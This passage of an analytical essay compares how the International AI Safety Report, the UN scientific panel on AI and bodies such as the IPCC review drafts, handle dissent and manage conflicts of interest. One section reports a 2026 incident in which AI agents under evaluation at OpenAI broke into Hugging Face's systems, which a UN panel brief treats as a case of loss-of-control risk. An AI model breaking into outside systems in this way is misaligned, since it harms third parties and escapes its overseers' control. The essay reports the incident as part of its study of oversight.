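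The acknowledgements do not list employers for these 71 people, although some have obvious interests. James Manyika and Allan Dafoe, for example, have held senior posts at Google and Google DeepMind. Three others, Ben Garfinkel, Theodora Skeadas and Tobin South, helped write the previous edition.

The consolidated draft went to the advisory panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists panel nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

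Many panel members work for the governments that nominated them. The UK government's July 2025 membership list for the *International AI Safety Report* includes at least a dozen people with posts in ministries or other public bodies. Japan's nominee was the chief technology officer of Sony. The members' duties include promoting the findings in their own countries, which fits poorly with their role as critics of the draft.

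In their executive summary, Bengio and colleagues include the nominees among "over 100 independent experts". The nominees are independent of the writing team, but it's hard to see how a ministry's science adviser is independent of government.

The 24 senior advisers are mostly academics and hold very different views about AI. Geoffrey Hinton has warned that it could threaten humanity's survival, while Arvind Narayanan is a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about the technology. This variety is reassuring, but under the 2024 rules the Chair chooses the advisers, and their role includes giving the writers direction. If they did so in 2026, they later reviewed a draft they had helped shape.

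The number of outside organisations has grown with each edition, as the acknowledgements show.

| | Interim report, May 2024 | First edition, January 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior advisers | 26 | 32 | 24 |
| Civil society reviewers | 4 | 19 | 30 |
| Industry reviewers | 0 | 14 | 18 |

The four organisations in the first column were all based in Britain. The interim report thanks them for comments but does not formally call them reviewers.

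Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both full editions, and OpenAI joined them for the second. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, reviewed the first, but no Chinese company reviewed the second. The label "civil society" is rather loose, since it includes NASSCOM, the trade association for India's technology industry.

Showing the draft to AI companies is useful because they know their own systems better than anyone else and can tell the writers when a passage misdescribes a test or relies on an outdated model. But the companies also have a reason to prefer milder wording. Without seeing their comments, outsiders can't tell whether the companies mainly corrected facts or mainly tried to soften findings, or whether they had much influence.

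At least five of the civil society reviewers also employed people who wrote the 2026 edition: SaferAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Alan Turing Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. One SaferAI employee led a chapter.

This overlap isn't evidence of bias, because the field is small, these organisations have many staff with different opinions, and a colleague can be a harsh critic. But the acknowledgements list only the organisations, so readers can't check whether an organisation's reviewer was independent of the colleague who wrote for the report.

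### What the public can see

No edition appears to have published its reviewers' comments, the writers' replies, or even the number of comments. An inquiry into an error like the Himalayan glacier claim would therefore have to ask the secretariat for its files.

The 2024 principles call for an open and publicly known process, subject to government confidentiality. The team has partly met that aim by describing the stages and naming the contributors. One argument for keeping the comments private is that a company might be more willing to explain a weakness in its product if competitors won't read the explanation. The secretariat could remove such details and publish the rest.

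Paragraph 7 of the principles requires transparency about the interests of contributors. The reports list the employers of writers and senior advisers, and sometimes note a change of job. The first edition, for example, notes that Pascale Fung contributed before joining Meta. But no declarations of interests appear to be public for any edition, and readers can't learn about grants, consultancy fees or shares from an employer's name.

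Publishing declarations is clearly feasible. The European Commission does it for the members of its own scientific panel on AI, along with their biographies.

Declarations would matter most for the Chair, who has the most power over the text. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation that researches safer forms of AI, and has listed it among his affiliations in the report since October 2025. He is also active in the policy debate. Speaking as a researcher rather than as Chair, he argued in Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* that an international agreement is in countries' rational interest.

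Bengio was right to separate the two roles, and the report makes no policy recommendations. It would also be hard to find a qualified chair who had no opinions about AI risk. But because he has strong views, it would be useful to have someone else confirm that he treated objections fairly.

Dissent notes are the only part of the review that readers have been able to see. The interim report has two, in a section called "Differing views", both from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish member of the panel. He thought the report's tone was "excessively negative" and that it should have assessed societal impacts and human rights.

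Neither full edition lists a section for differing views in its table of contents, but a dissenting note could also appear in a footnote. Even if there were no such notes, panel members could still have disagreed with parts of the report, since officials may be reluctant to disagree publicly with a report that their own government helped to set up.

It is hard to tell how Seoighe's objections affected the report. The introductory pages of the January 2025 edition contain more about AI's benefits than those of the interim report, including a statement that AI usually helps the people and organisations that use it. This may have been a response to his complaint about tone, but no published reply confirms it.

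The January 2025 edition also contains a two-page note that the reviewers probably never saw. After the writing ended on 5 December 2024, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than earlier models on difficult tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added the note to explain the results and warn readers that AI had advanced since the writing ended.

Bengio's addition is easier to defend than the late IPCC paragraph that McKitrick complained about, because Bengio labelled it as a note from the Chair and gave the date when writing of the report had stopped. Without it, he would have published a report that he knew was out of date. But nobody outside the team had a formal opportunity to challenge its judgement about what the o3 results meant for AI risk.

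### The secretariat's place in the UK government

Nine of the 14 secretariat staff for the 2026 edition worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier AI models. The other five worked at Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal that Bengio founded. Every secretariat member's employer therefore had close ties to either the report's sponsor or its Chair.

The British government also commissioned the series and owns the copyright. A British minister has written a foreword to each edition. The British member of the advisory panel in July 2025 was the chief scientific adviser of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which runs the institute. The interim report thanks the institute for its comments, and the 2026 edition cites the institute's research.

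Suppose a panel member objected that a paragraph gave too much weight to one of the institute's own tests. Under the 2024 rules, the institute's staff would collate the objection with other comments and coordinate any edit. Only the Chair could reject it. But someone who summarises hundreds of comments can make one look more or less important, perhaps without meaning to. The rules don't require staff to withdraw from handling comments on their employer's work.

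There is no public evidence that the secretariat has mishandled a comment. Bengio wrote in his forewords to the first two reports that the government had agreed to the writers' "complete independence", and he presumably would have objected if officials had broken that promise. An experienced secretariat is also useful because its staff understand the subject and can contact governments quickly.

The IPCC also relies on in-house staff, but its reviewers can look up their own comments in the published table. Publishing a similar table for the AI report would address most of the concern about the secretariat without moving it out of the institute.

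### Criticisms and replies

Few people have published detailed criticism of how the report handles review, perhaps because there is little to examine. Most published criticism of the report concerns its balance, scope and institutional home.

Pouget and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), wanted independent scientists to keep producing an annual report on the risks of advanced AI, much like the British-led one. But they thought it should include more of the world, draw on a wider range of sources and have a permanent home. They suggested that the UN lead a separate, broader assessment. They warned that having one organisation lead both could compromise the speed, focus and independence of the report on risks.

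The network of national AI safety institutes was one of the hosts considered for the report. Hosting it there would make the report less dependent on Britain, but it would still depend on governments, because most of the institutes are government bodies.

The team has since made the review more international. The reviewers of the 2026 edition included the African Centre for Technology Studies and AI Safety Asia, which had not reviewed the previous one. The Carnegie Endowment itself reviewed both full editions. There has been much less progress on finding a permanent home for the report.

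Bengio conceded in the interim report that it had probably missed some perspectives and evidence, and invited feedback. The first full edition highlighted gaps in the evidence and added material on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

Bengio and colleagues then narrowed the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping the first edition's treatment of bias, environmental harm, privacy and copyright. Someone who shared Seoighe's concern about societal impacts would probably consider this a step backwards. Bengio replied, in effect, that the analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement the UN's scientific panel on AI. He now co-chairs that panel, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

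This division of labour is sensible, and Bengio wrote that the team had consulted extensively before changing the scope. But the published account doesn't identify the people consulted or how many of them disagreed.

Another common worry about AI safety research is that it relies on speculation about catastrophe. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton computer scientist who worked on both full editions, told the university's school of public affairs that the debate had shifted from evidence towards speculation about existential risks. He still considered the first edition an important overview based on evidence.

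Kapoor was defending his own work, so his praise isn't conclusive. His participation is better evidence, because a chair who wanted only writers who shared his fears probably wouldn't have appointed Kapoor twice.

The team's best defence of its procedure is speed. The interim report came out about six months after the Bletchley summit. An annual report then proved too slow, so the team published an update on capabilities and their implications for risk in October 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2025*) and the Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) in November. An IPCC-style review would have taken longer than the month between the two updates.

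The need for speed justifies a short review and a Chair who can settle disputes quickly, but not keeping the comments private for years after publication. The InterAcademy Council's quick monitored review in 2010 suggests that a fast review can also have an outside arbiter.

### Government support and the next edition

The Chair's authority protected the 2026 edition from a problem that stopped governments from agreeing on a summary in Nairobi. A US Commerce Department official was on the panel in July 2025, but the countries listed in the published report do not include the United States. The report was published even though the United States, according to Bengio, had commented on earlier versions and declined to sign the final one.

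It isn't clear why the United States declined. It may have objected to the content, or it may have declined as part of its wider withdrawal from international bodies that winter. A dissent note would have shown readers which passages, if any, the United States disputed.

It is also unclear what signing would have meant, because the 2024 rules have no provision for governments to sign anything. PR Newswire's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) described the report as "backed by" the advisory panel. That seems too strong. According to the report, the panel gave only technical feedback, and the report carries a disclaimer that its text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any supporting government.

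Some governments have shown support for the report. Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords to the 2026 edition. The Australian government's web page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) summarises the findings and names Australia's panel member and reviewers. But no government has approved the wording, so any of them could easily disown an inconvenient finding.

No plan for a third edition appears to be public. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat was to explore options for later reports, but the UK government has not published a long-term arrangement since. The report was commissioned at one AI summit and launched just before others. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* notes that countries have agreed to host summits until 2028, but with informal governance and an ad hoc secretariat. If there is a third edition, its organisers will have to decide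 whether to update the rules, as paragraph 14 required before the second.

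## The UN scientific panel on AI: the members decide

The forty members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI decide together what goes into their reports. Governments don't approve the wording, so they can't negotiate findings out of the text as they did in Berlin. Neither of the panel's two co-chairs has the final authority that Bengio has over the International AI Safety Report. But the members who write the text also judge any objections to it, and they have not described any outside review of their first report.

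### How the UN chose the members

Governments created the panel by consensus in the UN General Assembly on 26 August 2025, through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). They asked the Secretary-General to hold an open call with published criteria and recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint to three-year terms. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, the call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, or about 65 for each seat. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026.

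The main criterion for membership was expertise in AI or a related field. The Secretary-General also had to balance regions and genders and give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. The resulting panel had 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regions.

The Secretary-General's list had as many names as there were seats, so the Assembly could have rejected the list but could not choose among candidates. This gave the Secretary-General most of the influence over who would write the reports.

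Governments had considered other designs. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, summarised the first draft, from March 2025, in *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. Under that draft, a committee of 20 experts would have overseen everything the panel published, and a second committee of 40 would have contributed to the work. The smaller committee would also have chosen the research topics and led the working groups, so it would largely have overseen its own work.

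The May draft of the resolution, described in CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, gave governments more influence by proposing a new body of governments that would meet twice a year, discuss the panel's work and give it input. By June the negotiators had dropped this body. Under the final resolution, the co-chairs can update the Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views, but governments cannot require a change to the panel's text.

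Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. He writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to have some say over how the panel ran itself and more say over nominations, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke represented one side, but the drafts are consistent with his account.

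### What members must disclose

Nominees must disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and those the Assembly appoints must keep their disclosures up to date.

Because the first disclosure is part of the nomination, it presumably goes to the officials who handle nominations for the Secretary-General. The resolution doesn't name anyone to receive later disclosures. It also doesn't require the UN to publish the disclosures, and it doesn't specify when a member should withdraw from work on a subject because of a declared interest.

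The same resolution calls for donations to the panel to be public, so governments clearly thought about publication. Yet a member's shares in an AI company can remain confidential, even though a foundation that pays for members' flights has to be named.

The disclosure rule became stricter during the negotiations. The June 2025 draft, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. The final text made disclosure compulsory but removed the draft's reference to "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The deletion probably makes little difference, since the final wording still covers interests that might affect a member's judgement.

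Members also have the legal status of UN experts on mission. Each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. A company therefore can't properly tell an employee on the panel what to write, but the employee may still want the company to do well.

Tucker and colleagues point out that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. In its FAQ, the UN panel cites the duty to disclose as a safeguard of its impartiality, but does not mention publishing the disclosures or having a committee review them.

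### What the secretariat may do

The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the panel's secretariat, which includes staff from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. According to the FAQ, the secretariat provides logistical and administrative help and "other substantive support as requested by the Panel". It doesn't direct the scientific work, and the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval".

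That last rule is in the FAQ but not in the resolution, which asks only for "appropriate Secretariat support" and gives nobody the power to approve the findings. The FAQ is therefore a fair reading of the panel's mandate, but the protection is weaker than an explicit ban on approval in the resolution would be. The rule also only prevents UN officials from blocking a finding. It doesn't show whether anyone outside the panel has checked it.

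The Preliminary Report names the secretariat's staff at the end. Three people from the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing. They answer to the panel on the content and language of its reports, and to the university only on administrative matters. This sensibly protects the members' control of the text.

Another nine officials from UN bodies served as rapporteurs. The staff list doesn't describe what they did, and the note about answering to the panel covers only the drafting staff. Three of the nine came from UNESCO, and the report cites at least four UNESCO publications, which puts UNESCO in a similar position to the UK AI Security Institute in the International AI Safety Report.

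Oweke reports that governments did not want to give the secretariat to the digital technologies office, because UN agencies compete for mandates and donors' money. The March draft had named the ITU, UNESCO and that office as sources of staff. Governments removed the names and asked the Secretary-General to draw on the whole UN system, but the same three bodies ended up at the centre of the secretariat.

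### Four months from first meeting to first report

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and published the Preliminary Report on 1 July, 120 days later. In that time they met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. They had little choice about the deadline, because the resolution requires the panel to present its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new UN forum that was due to meet in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

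The panel's account of this process doesn't mention outside reviewers, comments or replies. It describes the report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts" and lists "structured consultations" among its next steps. This suggests that the members mainly reviewed one another's work and left most of the consultation for later. That is consistent with the resolution, which lists reviewing among the activities that candidates must commit to.

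The panel may have had some outside advice without recording it. Under the resolution it can "consult informally with external experts", so a member could have sent a section to a colleague who knew the subject better. But the members choose whom to ask, and nobody has to record the answers or reply to them. If they ignored a good objection, there would be no public record of it.

The deadline ruled out a review like the IPCC's, whose two rounds would have taken 112 of the 120 days. Such a review would also have made the report less current. The members cited a 1 June news article about a chatbot lawsuit, which they could not have done if the text had gone to reviewers in the spring. A quick review like the InterAcademy Council's might have been possible, but the council had a narrower subject than the panel and an established system for finding reviewers.

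The reference list shows some signs of haste. Two neighbouring entries have different authors and titles but link to the same workshop paper on healthcare and African languages, so at least one must be wrong. A paper on sycophantic AI (chatbots that tell users what they want to hear) appears twice in a row. A reviewer or copy editor would probably have noticed these mistakes. They are small ones in a list of 386 references, and reports that had outside review contain similar ones.

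When the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) announced the report, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the secretariat, described its contents as "independently verified". The panel's published account gives no sign that anyone other than the authors verified them. Gill may have meant only that independent experts had assembled the evidence, but a reader could easily think that someone else had checked it.

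The panel's FAQ gives July 2026 as the date for its "inaugural annual report", but the panel called the document it released "preliminary" and announced that its first comprehensive report would follow in 2027.

### What "broad consensus" leaves out

In a disclaimer, the panel describes the Preliminary Report as a "broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Tucker and colleagues misquote this as "no member endorses every point", which would mean that all forty members disagreed with something. The panel's wording only allows for disagreement. However, the disclaimer also describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral". "Unilateral" is probably a slip for "unanimous", in which case at least one member disagreed with at least one finding.

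A formula like this makes sense because if all forty members had to accept every sentence, each would have a veto, like a government at an IPCC approval meeting. The formula also lets a specialist in children's rights sign a report that covers cybersecurity without vouching for every technical claim in it.

The disclaimer doesn't define a broad consensus. A 39-to-1 split would presumably qualify, and perhaps a 28-to-12 split would too. Readers also can't tell which passages caused disagreement, so they couldn't distinguish a member who rejected the warning that AI "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" from one who disliked a statistic about drug design.

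The UN panel's report doesn't show where its own members stood on scientific disagreements. This is a particular problem because the panel describes its mandate as documenting disagreements as well as consensus. The report's helpful section on gaps in the evidence explains, for example, that forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy differ widely because economists make different assumptions about adoption and new kinds of work. But that is a disagreement among economists in general. Seoighe's two dissent notes in the interim International AI Safety Report were more informative.

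Members have differed somewhat in emphasis in public. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, an AFP story, quoted Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, as saying in September that "investing in fear is not that helpful". In July, Bengio said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm. These statements are compatible. Bengio also argued against shouting about the risks at the September event, but he added that experts still disagree about what they can plausibly extrapolate from the evidence. Readers of the panel's reports would benefit from knowing how its forty experts divide on that question.

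### Members' employers and the panel's donors

According to the *Panel Members* page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the panel's members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. Oweke counted four members, a tenth of the panel, whose main job was at a large US technology company. Barral is presumably one of them. Oweke's count doesn't cover companies in other countries, and it can't include consultancy fees, research grants or shares, which only declarations of interests would reveal.

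Four members can't outvote the other 36, and they may understand AI systems that outsiders have never been able to examine. They could have more influence in a small working group, where one member might be the only person who knows in detail how companies test their models. The limit of two members per employer at least prevents one company from dominating the panel.

The panel also depends on donors, because the Assembly told the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources". The donors so far are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy. The secretariat acknowledged that the panel could not have done its work without them. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel did not disclose how much each donor gave, whether they gave money or help in kind, or what conditions they attached.

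No AI company is on the list of donors, but the resolution encourages the private sector to contribute. A developer could therefore help pay for an assessment of its own products, as long as the contribution was made public.

### The people who serve both AI bodies

Besides Bengio, at least two members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, have worked on the *International AI Safety Report*, both as senior advisers.

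Some overlap is natural in a small field, and it may stop the two bodies from duplicating each other's work. Bengio also has less power on the UN panel, where he shares the chair with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

The disadvantage is that agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it looks. One of the Preliminary Report's main themes is that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because they may have to act before the evidence is clear. The panel cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for this. A minister who reads the same warning in both reports might reasonably think that two groups of scientists had reached it separately, but one group partly relied on the other, and Bengio headed both.

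The two bodies are formally separate, as Pouget and colleagues wanted, but having the same leader creates a milder version of the problem they feared from a single organisation. It also makes each body less suitable to review the other.

### The critics' diagnosis

Tucker and colleagues, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, published their criticism on 8 July 2026, a week after the report. They argue that the panel asks the public to trust its members because they are scientists, without explaining how the members choose topics, settle disagreements or manage conflicts of interest. They say they have found no evidence of capture and don't doubt the members' integrity.

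One of the five, Virginia Dignum, disclosed that she had served on the UN advisory body whose 2024 report recommended creating the panel. She therefore had reason to want the panel to succeed, so her criticism is harder to dismiss as hostility. She may also have had her own ideas about how it should work. The AI Policy Lab (2025), where the five authors apparently work, had asked the UN to give the panel a scientific advisory board for "oversight and peer review", but governments did not include one in the resolution.

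The resolution has no approval step, and the FAQ rules out UN approval. Tucker and colleagues found it unclear whether governments could filter the panel's findings, as they do with IPCC summaries, but on this point the critics were too pessimistic. They are right that the panel works to a political calendar it doesn't control.

Tucker and colleagues make a stronger complaint about evidence. The report warns that many safety assessments come from the developers themselves, but it also cites company documents, including Anthropic's technical report on one of its own models. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to explain how it corrects for this. One of their examples is less convincing. They call the estimate of how fast AI agents are improving "developer-produced" or "developer-adjacent", but it appears to come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

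They also accuse the panel of emphasising frontier AI and catastrophic risk over harms from existing systems, and observe that this mirrors the research interests of some prominent members. The claim about emphasis is debatable. The report has whole sections on human rights, children, culture and the economy, and describes medical mistranslations in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. But the panel says it focused on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks and doesn't explain how it chose them, so readers can't tell whether the balance reflects the evidence or the members' interests.

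Tucker and colleagues also criticize the panel for dwelling on the inadequacy of governance instead of building on rules already in force, such as the EU's AI Act and China's regulations on algorithms. Panel members may have had a good answer. If they had sent the draft to outside specialists in those laws, they would probably have heard the objection before publication and could have answered it in the report.

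### Speed, scrutiny and missing rules

Oweke's analysis, written in June 2026, three weeks before the report came out, raised a concern about the trade-off between speed and scrutiny. The IPCC takes six or seven years to complete an assessment, and the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), a similar body for nature, takes about three. Those long cycles leave time for extensive review. The UN panel has to produce a report every year and can publish shorter thematic briefs in between.

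Oweke also pointed out that the resolution doesn't set out how the panel should adopt rules of procedure. Governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. At the IPCC and IPBES, member governments decide the rules for reviewing drafts, making decisions and handling conflicts of interest. Oweke thought the UN panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs would have to write such rules without guidance from governments.

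The panel doesn't appear to have published rules of procedure, which makes it difficult to hold the panel to account for how it handles an objection. The IPCC's rule on recording differences of opinion was public, so critics could show that the IPCC had not followed it. Someone with the same complaint about the UN panel could only argue that it ought to have such a rule.

The panel's documents suggest a partial reply to both sets of critics. The members serve in a personal capacity, have promised not to take instructions and must disclose their interests. They come from many countries and disciplines, which should make it harder for one school of thought to control the text. The evidence dilemma also applies to the panel's own work, since a report that spent another year in review might have reached governments too late to be useful.

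These are good answers to the fear that a government or a company might dictate the findings, but they help less if the members make a mistake. Forty people with different backgrounds will catch many of one another's errors, but on a specialised subject only two or three may know enough to do so, and they probably wrote the passage. The IPCC's chapter on Asia also had authors from several countries, and none of them removed the false date for the Himalayan glaciers.

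### The first thematic brief and the 2027 report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. It concerned an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions for losing control of AI had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

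The panel issued the brief as an "advance unedited version" to make it available while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. The label refers to editing, so the science may still have been reviewed, but the announcement doesn't mention outside reviewers. Oweke had written that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The resolution doesn't set a standard of review for either.

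Conflicts of interest matter more in a brief about one company than in a general survey. Barral's employer competes directly with OpenAI. Bengio is co-president of the AI safety organisation LawZero and said that the incident raised "serious questions" about how developers train agents today. There is no evidence that these interests affected the brief, and many researchers without them would agree with Bengio. But without a published rule on recusal, readers can't tell whether the panel considered recusal or whether Barral worked on the brief.

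Outside review would also have been valuable because much of the evidence about the agents' behaviour must have come from OpenAI's records. Later that day, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, the Secretary-General, António Guterres, strongly supported the brief and encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage further. Any mistakes those experts found would already be in a document he had endorsed.

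The panel could set up a proper review for the comprehensive report due in 2027. The plans in the Preliminary Report don't specify whether outside experts will see a draft, who will judge their comments or whether the panel will publish its replies. Oweke expected the panel's authority to depend on decisions made before the first annual report. If the comprehensive report counts as that first report, the members still have time to make those decisions.

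Governments can't change the text of the panel's reports, but they could close the panel down. In 2027, during its 82nd session, the General Assembly is due to review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the panel's creation, and it may then decide whether the panel should continue.

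## One reviewer comment under each procedure

An outside reviewer might well have questioned a passage in the executive summary of the UN panel's Preliminary Report. The passage cites a study finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can accomplish "has been doubling every four to seven months" (United Nations), and adds that if this continues, AI agents will soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks.

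Suppose the panel had sent this passage out as a draft in June 2026. A university statistician replies asking for a caveat, because METR, which produced the measurements, says that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR did give this warning, but the review and the statistician are invented.

### Is the statistician right?

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR takes the measurements. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they need. It then runs an AI system on each task six times and fits a curve showing how the system's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The panel's phrase "can accomplish" therefore means something closer to "has an even chance of accomplishing".

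METR posted the warning on 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, and the warning was still there in early September. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set took people eight hours or longer, according to METR (2026). If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, there is little data on where its success rate drops to half, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

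This is a weak objection to the doubling rate, because most of the measurements behind the panel's range were probably well under 16 hours. Leading models had a horizon of only around 110 minutes when *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A chart in the panel's report gives a doubling time of 6.6 months before October 2024 and 4.6 months since, and the labels on its scale stop at four hours.

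The objection is much stronger against the forecast in the next sentence. Sixteen hours is two working days, so a forecast about tasks lasting weeks goes well beyond what METR could reliably measure. At the panel's rates, a model with a 16-hour horizon would reach a 40-hour working week in about five to nine months, and METR's tasks could not have confirmed this.

The statistician could also have cited an analysis by METR (2026) of errors in the human completion times. Correcting these errors might reduce the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though METR considered anything from no reduction to 60% possible. At a doubling time of 4.6 months, a 30% reduction would delay the forecast by about two and a half months and have little effect on the trend.

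The best response would therefore be to accept the comment in part, by keeping the doubling rate and adding a caveat to the forecast.

METR has since changed its tasks. On 20 November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, this update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. A reviewer writing now couldn't simply repeat the 16-hour figure, because it described the old tasks.

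The panel's forecast also seems to have held up. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but if they are right, progress has been slightly faster than the panel's range. The caveat would still have been justified in June, when nobody had tested models on enough tasks of that length.

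### What each body would do with the comment

In the table, "unknown" means that the main published account of a procedure doesn't contain the answer. The Health Effects Institute's row covers how it handles studies it has funded.

| Procedure | Who receives the comment | Who may reject it | Are reasons owed? | Who can overrule a rejection | Who can block publication | What the public could learn |
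|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC chapter | Technical Support Unit | The chapter's authors | Yes, in writing | Nobody; Review Editors can only object | Governments, in principle, by refusing to accept the chapter | The drafts, comments and replies, after acceptance |
| Summary approved by governments (IPCC, Global Environment Outlook) | Government delegates, if one of them raises it | Any government | Unknown | Nobody | Any government can block the summary | Mainly what observers and journalists report |
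| US National Academies | The authors, without the reviewer's name | The authors | Yes, in writing | A monitor can demand a better answer but can't rewrite the text | The Office of Peer Review | The reviewers' names, but not their comments |
| Health Effects Institute | The Review Committee | The committee, for its commentary; the researchers, for their report | Unknown | Nobody; the committee can publish its disagreement | Unknown | The report and the committee's commentary |
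| International AI Safety Report | The secretariat | The Chair | Unknown | Nobody | Unknown | Who reviewed the draft, and any dissent note |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Unknown | The panel's members | Unknown | Nobody outside the panel | Unknown | Nothing, unless the panel chooses to publish it |

At the IPCC, the authors might reply, correctly, that the doubling rate comes mainly from shorter tasks, but that would not answer the objection to the forecast. A Review Editor could point this out. If the authors still refused to add a caveat, the editor could mention the disagreement in a separate written report. The statistician would see the authors' written reply only after governments had accepted the IPCC report. By then the IPCC's procedure for correcting errors probably wouldn't help, since a missing caveat is hardly an error of fact.

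The sentence is in an executive summary, so if the panel worked like the IPCC, governments would also negotiate it. The statistician would need a delegate to propose the caveat and every other government to accept it. Deleting the forecast instead would resolve the objection but also remove a warning that policymakers could use.

The National Academies would give the statistician the best chance of a proper answer. A monitor who compared the reply about shorter tasks with the revised draft could ask why the forecast still had no caveat, and the report could not be published until the monitor's concerns were settled. The authors could still keep their wording if they defended it well. The InterAcademy Council had a stricter written standard. Its board released a report only when satisfied that the authors had "thoughtfully considered and incorporated" the reviewers' feedback. Taken literally,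 this would require authors to accept bad comments as well as good ones, which the council almost certainly did not intend.

The Health Effects Institute's procedure would work better for METR's original study than for the panel's summary of it. The Review Committee could print a warning about the longest tasks beside the study and repeat it in the statement for non-scientists. It could also ask an analyst to check the calculations and recalculate the trend without those tasks. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so the analyst would not have to negotiate for access, as the institute did with the air pollution studies. METR has already run a similar check, in which capping task lengths at eight hours reduced its 50% horizons by 10 to 15%.

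At the International AI Safety Report, the statistician could appeal to paragraph 10 of the UK government's 2024 principles, under which reports should acknowledge the limitations of the evidence they cite, where relevant. But the Chair would decide whether the caveat was relevant, and if the Chair refused it, only a member of the advisory panel could respond with a dissent note.

The UN panel's members would be free to accept the comment, ignore it or never discuss it. They would probably have been sympathetic, because elsewhere in the report they warn that some tests have become so easy that they no longer distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. That is close to the statistician's point, but they didn't apply it to their own forecast. The panel also calls the report a snapshot that requires "a commitment to revision", so a later brief could add the caveat, though the statistician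 would have no way to insist on it.

Only the National Academies give someone outside the author team the power to hold back a report over a poor reply to a reviewer. The Health Effects Institute also separates its arbiter from the authors, but relies on publishing the arbiter's opinion rather than on changing the text. The IPCC also relies mainly on publicity, because authors know that anyone can eventually read their replies. The International AI Safety Report relies on the Chair's judgement, though panel members can fall back on a dissent note. The UN panel relies on its members' judgement alone.

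These differences would matter little if the authors were willing to add the caveat, as many would be, since it takes one clause and they have little reason to resist it. If they refused, the National Academies' monitor might get the text corrected before publication, but there would be no public record of the dispute. The IPCC's record would show the refusal, but only after the forecast had been published without the caveat.

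### A reviewer from an AI company

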